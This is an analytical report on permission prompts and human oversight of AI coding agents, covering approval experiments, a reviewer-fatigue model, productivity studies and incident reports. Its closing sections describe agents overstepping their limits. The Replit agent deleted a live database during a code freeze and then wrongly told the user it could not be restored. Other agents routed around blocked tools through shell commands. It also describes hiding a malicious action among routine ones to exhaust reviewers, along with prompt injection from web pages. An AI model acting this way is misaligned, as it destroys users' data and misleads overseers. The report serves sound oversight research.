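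| Pay for the nonrefundable flight | **Stop** and show the name, dates, total and refund terms | A mistake could cost $600 |
| Tell Ana the arrival time | Continue, but **stop** if there are two Anas or the message says anything more | The user asked for this message and no other |
| Email the itinerary to an address that a web page supplies | Refuse | The instruction didn't come from the user |

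The agent stops three times if there is only one Ana. Under the cloud browser's documented defaults in November 2026, the user would also get a prompt for each new website and another for the hotel, or six more prompts if there are five new websites. Most of these would come before the prompt about the $600 payment. Under Claude in Chrome's rules as of August, the user would have to make the payment themselves.

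The payment prompt is worthwhile even for a user who catches only 5% of mistakes, since it prevents $0.60 of expected loss. Its main drawback is delay, because the fare may rise while the user is asleep. To avoid the delay, the user could approve in advance any suitable flight under $700, and a card with a $700 limit would enforce that cap even if the agent misread the price.

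## Experiments on people who supervise agents: approving steps, automatic review and writing rules

The trip example assumed that a user catches 90% of the mistakes shown in a confirmation prompt. In experiments, people caught only 14% to 76% of bad actions, depending on their task and on what the prompt showed. A vendor could try to avoid this problem by letting users write rules in advance instead of judging every action as it comes up.

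### A simulated day with 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested that idea in a preregistered experiment. The analysis covers 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day. The assistant sorted the user's inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a ride to the airport in the afternoon, and finished the travel plans in the evening.

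The user's requests called for 11 of the 18 actions, such as booking the $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions, or posting publicly that the user was traveling. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Step approval:** the participant allowed or denied every action.
- **Automatic review:** a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
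- **Written rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information). Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

| | Step approval | Automatic review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
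| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Written rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than step approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went ahead. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

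Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, including 94% under step approval and 97% with automatic review, so the extra overreach brought little benefit. Written rules cut the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small and uncertain to count as a real difference. They might save more time over weeks of use, since people write them only once.

The groups were not fully randomized. Yan assigned the first 100 submissions at random, which left only 16 usable participants with written rules, and then recruited more people for that group alone. In the initial sample, written rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than step approval (9.8 to 40.2). This comparison is less precise than the full-sample one but avoids the non-random recruitment, and both show a difference in the same direction.

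The automatic reviewer in this study could only allow an action or pass it to a person, whereas the one in Claude Code's auto mode can block actions. If Yan's reviewer had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the airport ride. Participants let most of the required actions through but also approved 46% of the overreach, which limited the value of flagging every case.

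### Why writing rules protected people less

Participants mostly used their rules to postpone the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories, which is close to having no rules.

The written-rules group faced 245 cases of overreach in total:

- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Allow" rules let 15 run automatically.
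- "Ask" rules produced 199 prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

Of the overreach that went ahead, 90% did so because a person had approved it. When a prompt appeared, participants with written rules approved overreach 67% of the time, compared with 40% under step approval. Their approval rate was higher for each of the seven actions.

Selection could explain part of this gap, but not all of it. People who banned access to private information never saw a prompt about it, so those who did see one may have been more permissive to begin with. But even if every action that a "never" rule blocked counts as a refusal, 60% of the overreach still went ahead, compared with 40% under step approval.

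Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, because the people with written rules saw fewer prompts. Someone who has just asked to be consulted about spending may take the prompt as a sign that the system is working, and relax. This is a guess, because Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

One reason so few people committed to "never" is that the categories were broad, and three of them covered both wanted and unwanted actions. A ban on spending, for example, would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. That can't be the full explanation, because only ten of 35 people banned actions involving private information, even though both of those actions were overreach. People couldn't know in advance what the assistant would try to read, so keeping the choice open may have seemed prudent.

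Participants also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, they had said how the assistant should handle some example actions. In 56 cases of overreach, the action matched one they had answered "never" to but came under an "ask" rule, and participants approved 24 of these. Refusing to let an assistant read your messages is harder when it seems to be helping with your trip than when you consider the idea in general.

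Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in protection. Yan suggests showing people what an "ask" rule will send back to them, and offering narrower rules, such as one allowing messages to a particular person. A real product would also need a model to sort each tool into a category. In Yan's tests of such a model, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

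### Why one group refused 60% and another 14%

Under step approval, Yan's participants refused about 60% of the overreach they saw. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

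| | Yan, step approval | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 from outside the software industry | 20 volunteers | 1,053 paid testers |
| Their task | Supervise an assistant | Approve or deny an agent's actions | Take part in a coding study |
| Prompts | 18 | 12 | Varied, with 50 or more in long sessions |
| Bad requests | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 1 per session |
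| Type of danger | Unrequested purchases, posts, deletions and data access | Actions that broke a restriction the user had set | A clearly dangerous command |
| Bad requests refused | 60% | 45% | 13.6% |

The number of prompts explains only a small part of the gap. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much chance to tire.

The instructions probably matter more. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and asked them to answer carefully. Judging the prompts was their whole task, whereas Anthropic's testers had code to produce and the prompts interrupted that work.

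Bad requests were also much more common in Yan's study than in Anthropic's test, where testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. A participant in Yan's study who saw a lounge pass, a bank record and a public post within a few minutes had good reason to distrust the next request. People do badly at visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a scanned bag, when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of these misses to drifting attention. People's attention can also drift when they read prompts, though that is a different task from searching images.

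Anthropic's testers should have found the danger easier to recognize, since a clearly dangerous command leaves less room for doubt than an offer of $12 travel insurance. But Yan's prompts were in everyday language, and a shell command takes some effort to read. Yan's participants could also refuse a lounge pass just because they didn't want one, so some of the 60% refusal rate reflects taste more than vigilance. An unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight lowered that rate, because 88% of participants approved it, and many people would welcome such a call. Without it, participants refused 68% of the overreach.

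No study has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Anthropic's figure is the better guide to how developers respond when they see dozens of routine prompts while trying to finish something. Yan's figure is closer to what a vendor might hope for when users see a few plainly worded prompts and expect to judge them, and even then four in ten bad actions would go ahead.

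Better approval prompts can help people catch more unsafe requests. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, which a conventional prompt doesn't mention. A redesigned prompt quoted the user's restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw rows. With this design, people refused 76% of unsafe requests.

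Most of that gain came from simply giving people the relevant facts. Those who got the same facts as a list of events in time order refused 68%, and the difference between the two displays could be due to chance. People also took a median of 33 seconds to respond to the redesigned prompt, twice as long as with the conventional one, and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests (86% versus 92%). A half-minute delay is reasonable before an agent sends a client's data, but too long to require before every command.

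### Flawed code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well programmers catch mistakes in an agent's finished work. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent on six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that passed the supplied tests despite a silent defect, and one that visibly failed them. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

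Visible failures were hard to miss, because a comment pointed out the problem and participants could not submit the code until the tests passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the misses with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of the programmers who missed a defect had checked something. In one task, the agent's code added up members' bills but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a canceled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

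| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects by other routes, such as editing the code directly. They most often missed a defect because they checked the wrong thing. In five cases, the programmer had output on screen that showed the defect but misread it. A vendor that logs whether users open the changed files or rerun the tests would therefore learn little about whether they are catching errors.

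Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success also varied widely by task, from 8% on merging class timetables to 75% on the billing task.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, programmers fixed 12 of 24. When a single correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in that situation, so the drop could easily be smaller than it looks.

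If the effect fades that fast, an occasional planted error would do little to keep users alert. Similarly, the visual-search article reports that, of several remedies tried for missing rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and those also produced more false alarms.

These were short exercises with planted defects, and a third of the agent's solutions contained a silent defect. Programmers may be more careful with code they have to maintain, or less careful when nearly everything the agent writes is correct.

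### What practitioners say they do

Experiments put people in artificial situations, so it also helps to know how people describe their own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests.

Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

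These answers probably overstate how careful respondents are, since few people like to admit to carelessness. The sample also consists of volunteers, many of them from online communities about software and AI. But respondents do seem to focus their attention sensibly. 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

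The practitioners' stated limits are stricter than the rules in Yan's experiment. In the survey, 62% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it administrator rights. Only 29% of Yan's participants banned access to private information. Practitioners may know better what can go wrong, but it is also easy to hold to a limit in a survey, where it isn't tested. Yan's participants often approved things they had earlier said they would never allow.

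Salerno and colleagues warn vendors against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" 40 times may trust the action or may just be tired. This is a problem for agents that learn permissions from past choices, and for Yan's suggestion that the system could offer a new rule after a series of approvals. The user would have to confirm the rule, but a person who has stopped reading prompts may well confirm it without reading it.

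Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on with a new approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether that approach respected the refusals. A user who refuses a request to read a password file might mean that the agent may not read that file, or that it may not do anything that needs the password. Most approval prompts don't let the user specify which.

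### When more prompts let more danger through

Many of these practitioners describe their attention as something that runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns that idea into a model. A guard scores each of an agent's actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until they have reviewed C requests. After that, each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. For the nth request beyond the limit, the catch rate is

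d = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never below 0.2,

where n counts all requests so far.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, using a language model's risk scores. With a limit of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. With a limit of 50, sending everything let 39% through, and sending the best share, the riskiest 72%, let 22% through. Sending too many actions wears the reviewer out before a dangerous one arrives, but if the guard sends too few, it lets dangerous actions run without review.

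Those percentages are a poor guide for an actual product, because Turan had labeled about two-thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. That share is far smaller in ordinary work, so the best share to send for review should be much smaller too.

The model changes the expected-cost rule. That rule makes a prompt worthwhile when its cost c is less than pdH, the harm it can expect to prevent. Now suppose each prompt also lowers the catch rate on later prompts by s, and that those later prompts carry a total expected harm of L (the sum of pH for each). The condition becomes

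c + sL < pdH.

The new term, sL, is the extra harm expected from later actions because this prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose a reviewer is already past the limit and their catch rate has fallen to 90%. If 20 more prompts are coming, each with $5 of expected harm, L is $100. Each prompt lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, so one more adds $2.00 of expected harm, on top of $0.50 of the reviewer's time. If one action in a thousand is unwanted, a prompt is justified only when the action could do at least about $2,800 of harm, compared with $556 under the simpler rule.

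The effect on a whole session can be large. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. Every fifth one carries $5 of expected harm, and the other 80 carry two cents each. Turan's reviewer, with a limit of 25 requests, would produce these results:

| Policy | Prompts | Expected harm that gets through | Cost of the person's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | $101.60 | $0 | $101.60 |
| Ask about the 20 riskier actions | 20 | $1.60 | $10.00 | $11.60 |
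| Ask about everything | 100 | $46.70 | $50.00 | $96.70 |

Asking about everything costs almost as much as never asking, and it lets through about 29 times as much harm as asking only about the riskier actions. But the example assumes that the vendor can tell which actions are riskier. Turan's guard was bad at this on difficult cases. To catch every dangerous action, it had to send practically everything to the person.

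An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% kept the reviewer from tiring for about 100 harmless actions, but then its protection also began to fail.

These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan says that the harm from excessive prompting follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The simulation assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which is clearly too generous. The assumed drop of two points per prompt may also be too steep, since the catch rate among Anthropic's testers fell by about 12 points over 50 or more prompts, or roughly a quarter of a point per prompt. At that rate, the attention used up in the $100 example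 would be worth about $0.24 instead of $2.00.

In Yan's results, the people who answered the most prompts also refused the most overreach, so they show no sign of fatigue, but 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone. To measure how fatigue grows with the number of prompts, researchers would have to show people a dangerous request after a randomly chosen number of harmless ones, while those people were busy with their own work.

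## Cursor and other coding agents: what more delegation does to output

Permission prompts take time as well as attention, so vendors expect people to get more done when an agent asks for permission less often. Most studies of this count merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted. One of the studies looked at the effect of changing a default, but that default was not a permission setting.

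### When agent mode became Cursor's default

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Until February 2025, its users chose between Chat, Composer (a tool for editing several files at once) and Agent. Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025), dated 19 February, announced that conversations would now start in agent mode. The change covered new and existing users, who could still pick "Edit" for precise changes or "Ask" for questions, according to Cursor's *V0.46 Available Now on Mac & Windows!*

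Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied how Cursor's coding agent affects output, using 15 weeks of data from Cursor. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that 24 organizations using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests than eight similar ones that did not. State of AI's *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies*, a consultant's review, says the "eligible" organizations had used Cursor since before the agent launched, while the "baseline" organizations weren't using it.

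The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If the eligible organizations went from 100 merges a week to 150 while the baseline group went from 100 to 108, the estimated effect would be 39%, because 150 is 39% more than 108. A holiday that slowed both groups equally would not change the estimate.

Organizations did not reverse a significantly larger share of their changes soon after merging them, and bug fixes made up a smaller share of merges. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the share of bug fixes can fall while their number rises. If 20 of 100 merges used to be bug fixes and now 24 of 139 are, the share has dropped from 20% to 17%, but the team is fixing more bugs. The extra merges were probably not just the old work cut into smaller pieces, since Plushcap, summarizing Cursor's own post, reports that the average size of a merged pull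 request stayed stable.

The study's main strength is its timing, because Cursor rather than individual users picked the date. But the comparison group has only eight organizations, and they may have had reasons for avoiding Cursor that also affected their output. Other changes may have affected output too. The same release let the agent search the web without being told to, and Anthropic released a stronger coding model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five days later.

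The study is reasonable evidence that people produce more when a product nudges them to hand over whole tasks. It is almost no evidence about permission prompts, because a different setting controlled those. Cursor (2024) had introduced "Yolo Mode", which let the agent run terminal commands automatically, two months before the default changed. A user could start in agent mode and still approve every command.

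Users can easily lose track of the permission setting. In the forum thread *How can I require Cursor to ask for my approval*, one person remembers that Cursor used to ask before every shell command and then stopped, though they hadn't knowingly changed anything.

Cursor changed its permission default about a year after Sarkar's data end. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists Auto-review as the recommended default since 29 May 2026. Auto-review runs pre-approved actions at once, puts other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to an automated reviewer. A week earlier, Cursor had stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users. They can get the same effect by choosing the Allowlist mode and leaving the list empty, but few are likely to work that out.

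### A burst of speed and more complicated code

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a less encouraging pattern in open-source projects. The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the configuration files that direct Cursor's agent and found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

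In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from static analysis (software that looks for likely faults without running the code) rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high.

He and colleagues argue that the messier code slowed later work. That is plausible, but it probably explains only part of the slowdown. According to State of AI, the study's estimates imply that warnings would have to rise almost fivefold to cancel the gain in speed. Some developers may have stopped using Cursor even though its configuration file stayed in the project. Half of these projects had three contributors or fewer, so one person stopping could have a large effect.

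Sarkar's 15 weeks were long enough to detect a gain that fades after two months, so timing probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies. Companies may also keep using a tool because they pay for it, and may review code more strictly than a project with two volunteers. But Sarkar's quality measures would also miss most of what He and colleagues found, because teams seldom reverse a change that works, even if it makes the next change harder.

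### Microsoft's engineers

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), by Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. The company was rolling out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI from January to April 2026. Engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. Daniel Vaughan's *What 24% More Merged PRs Tells Us About Rolling Out Codex CLI* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7% for that increase.

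The gain lasted through all four months and came on top of any benefit these engineers already got from Copilot in their code editors, which included an agent mode. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it has an interest in a good result for Copilot CLI, but the study also covered a rival's product.

The 24% gain came while Claude Code still asked before most edits and commands by default, as it did throughout the study. Some engineers will have loosened their settings, but a gain of this size doesn't seem to depend on a default without prompts.

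### From lines of code to released software

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before people can use the product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

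| Output | After adopting all three, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer together raised commits to 2.4 times the original level. Agents that work alone, the most autonomous kind, raised that level by only about a sixth.

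Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. If both have equal weight, output is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The estimate is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If the code that arrives (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and human effort stays fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code would not raise output by more than 26%, because nobody would be available to handle the extra code.

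Releases are a coarse measure, since a team that writes more code may still publish one version a month, with more in each. But data from four app marketplaces show a similar pattern. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, while total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether users haven't found them. Their data also exclude software that companies build for internal use.

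### Anthropic's 25%

When Anthropic announced the new default in August 2026, it said that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". This is the productivity figure most directly relevant to permission prompts, but Anthropic did not give the period, the comparison group or any adjustment for differences between users. It is unclear whether these users shipped more than other people or more than they had before.

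Auto mode was not yet the default, so either these people had turned it on or their employers had. Selection alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose half of a company's engineers merge six pull requests a week, the other half merge three, and auto mode has no effect on anyone. If two-thirds of the busier engineers adopt it but only one-third of the others do, adopters will average five pull requests a week and everyone else four, a difference of 25%.

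This example depends on fairly strong selection. At Microsoft, engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than engineers who had created none. Odds like those would produce a gap of only about 5% in the example. Selection into auto mode could well be stronger, though, because auto mode is most useful to people with a lot of routine code to write. Harding (2026), who runs a company that measures code output, says heavy AI users are also often senior engineers, often work at startups, and use AI more when their work is already going well.

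Anthropic could remove some of this bias by comparing each person's output before and after the switch. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* describes a study of 16,223 developers that did something similar for GitHub Copilot, tracking each person over 43 weeks and adjusting for the time they spent actively coding. This method accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for changes that coincide with the switch, such as a big, easy project arriving the same week someone turns on auto mode.

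Until Anthropic publishes a method, the 25% is best read as a sign that people who open many pull requests like auto mode. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the benefit to customers could be much smaller. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, pull requests rose by 150% and releases by 30%. At the same ratio, 25% more pull requests would mean about 5% more releases.

### What a merge leaves out

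Counts of pull requests also become harder to compare over time because the size of pull requests changes. Hyrax's *Cursor's Data* (2026), citing a report by Cursor, puts the share of pull requests with at least 1,000 changed lines at 8% in January 2025 and 13.8% in May 2026. A team could merge as many pull requests as it did last year and still give its reviewers far more code to read.

A merge also doesn't prove that another person has checked the code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests by agents, mostly from May 2026, in established GitHub projects. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The median time to merge was 25 minutes for Claude Code and 11 minutes for Codex, which leaves little time for reading. The person who gave the agent the task may have read the code before submitting it, but GitHub would not record that.

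So far, reversal rates do not suggest that agents' merged code is generally worse than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reversed Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people. But developers may give agents simpler jobs, which would lower the agents' reversal rates.

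### From approving steps to reviewing results

In early 2025, developers could still read nearly everything an agent wrote. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of participants said they read every line of AI-generated code. Screen recordings showed that participants spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

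That is much harder with several agents running at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually has three or four auto mode sessions open and checks on them when needed. The engineer goes back to approving actions when Claude reviews colleagues' code, because mistakes there affect other teams.

Removing approval prompts moves some of the work from the person running the agent to whoever reviews the result. A developer who answers forty prompts a day, at half a minute each, spends 20 minutes on them. If the developer puts that time into one more large pull request, a colleague might easily spend longer than that reviewing it. The developer's output goes up, and a vendor that counts pull requests will see an improvement, but the team may be no faster.

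Skill at specifying and judging work matters more when developers delegate more. Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to ask Cursor's agent for plans and explanations, and that they accepted more of its code. They may give better instructions, recognize acceptable changes faster, or simply check less, and acceptance rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A randomized test of the starting mode

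To isolate the effect of a default, a vendor has to decide by lottery who gets which one. Here is how a test of permission modes could work:

1. Take new teams, plus existing teams whose members have never chosen a mode.
2. Randomly assign each team to start in either an ask-first mode or automatic review, with the same model, tools and sandbox.
3. Let everyone change modes whenever they like, and record when they do.
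4. Compare the teams by the mode they started in, whatever they used later.
5. Continue for at least six months, since the gains in open-source projects faded after two.

Teams are a better unit for assigning auto mode than individuals because colleagues review each other's code and copy each other's habits. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were more than three times as high when over a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had used it. If only some members of a team had auto mode, the two groups would soon become hard to distinguish.

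The fourth step prevents selection bias. If busy engineers abandon the ask-first mode, they still count in the ask-first group, so the comparison measures the effect of the default itself. Researchers can also estimate how automatic review affects the output of people who use whichever mode is the default. Suppose 85% of one group and 35% of the other use automatic review, and the first group's output is 5% higher. Dividing 5% by the 50-point difference in use gives an effect of about 10% for those people, provided that the default affects output only through the mode they use.

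The test should measure output by more than merges. It could also count releases, changes still in place after 90 days, and the hours colleagues spend reviewing. It should count harmful actions too, as identified by graders who don't know which mode a team started in.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three similar experiments, in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave a random subset of developers an AI autocomplete tool. Across 4,867 developers, the tool increased completed tasks by an estimated 26%, but the standard error was 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Detecting a 5% effect would require a standard error of about 2.5 points, which means roughly 17 times as many developers, or more than 80,000.

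Detecting rare harms also requires large samples. If serious harm occurred in one session in 10,000 under one default and half as often under the other, the test would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if incidents clustered in a few teams. An outside researcher could hardly collect that many sessions, but the vendor of a popular agent could.

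Letting people switch also avoids a problem in a recent experiment by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task that developers submitted. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI. It also found that developers struggled to report how long a task took when they worked on something else while the agent ran, which is another reason to measure finished work instead of hours.

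Anthropic came close to such a test in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on some plans and left it optional on others. But customers on different plans differ too much for a clean comparison. If Anthropic had chosen the early group at random from customers on all its plans, the staggered start would have been a randomized experiment with very little extra effort.

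## Deleted files and databases: what incident reports say about permissive settings

A test comparing rare harms under two defaults would need hundreds of thousands of sessions, and no vendor has published one. The main alternative is public reports from people whose files or databases an agent destroyed. Many describe in detail what went wrong, but the reports can't show how often such losses happen under any setting.

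### 290 reports of damaged files and leaked secrets

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to a user's files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

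Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a flaw without showing that it caused harm. The researchers read 100 reports and drew up a set of labels for the causes. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. A report could receive more than one label.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
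|---|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 | It deleted files it was supposed to rename |
| The model did not follow an instruction | 56 | The instruction had dropped out of a long session |
| The model obeyed an attacker's text | 21 | A web page told it to leak secrets |
| A guardrail failed | 147 | The agent could not open a file with its reading tool, so it used a shell command |
| The access policy was too rigid | 130 | A fixed rule let the agent overwrite anything in the project |
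| The user had turned approvals off | 80 | The user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts a session |
| The user approved an uninformative prompt | 31 | The prompt showed a command but not its effect |

The last two rows count the reports in which the user played a part. Together they cover 105 reports, fewer than the sum of the two rows because a few reports had both causes. Careful review would not necessarily have prevented the damage in all 105. In the 31 cases where a person saw a prompt, it didn't prevent the damage, and nobody knows how many of the other users would have refused if they had seen one.

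Strict settings contributed to some of the damage too. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Other protections covered less than their names suggested. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Critical incident*, the editor's "External-File Protection" applies to its file-editing tools but not to terminal commands, which can delete anything the user can.

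### Commands that hide their effects

A command's text often doesn't determine what it will do, as the earlier "make clean" example showed. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a project containing a malicious package. The prompt shows the ordinary command "cargo build", but the package's build script reads the user's private login key and changes their shell settings. Approving "python3 setup.py" likewise means approving whatever is in that script.

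Short commands can also do something other than what they appear to do. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because the shell treats "~" as shorthand for that folder. Long commands can be hard to review. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, the approval prompt displayed a script that checked for the file, made the edit and searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to allow future "sed -i" commands without asking, though "sed -i" can rewrite any file the user has permission to change.

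This caps the catch rate in the expected-cost rule. If the danger isn't visible in the prompt, an attentive user will catch it no more often than a careless one, unless the attentive user reads the script.

### Replit, July 2025: a freeze the product could not enforce

Replit is a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. While Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app, the agent deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

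Lemkin had tried to impose a strict setting. He had declared a code freeze, and an instruction file told the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr counts eleven further warnings in capital letters. But these were only text instructions to the model. Replit had no planning-only mode at the time and no way to enforce a freeze, so the permissive setting was effectively the vendor's choice. Replit had also chosen to use one database for both testing and the live app, which Lemkin had not realized.

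The deletion was clearly overreach. An approval prompt would probably have stopped it, because any request to change something would have looked wrong during a freeze. On an ordinary day a prompt might not have stopped it, because the command, "npm run db:push", sounds like a routine update and mentions neither deletion nor the live database.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. But Replit could already restore a database to an earlier point in time, according to Neon, which supplied the databases. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that could be recovered.

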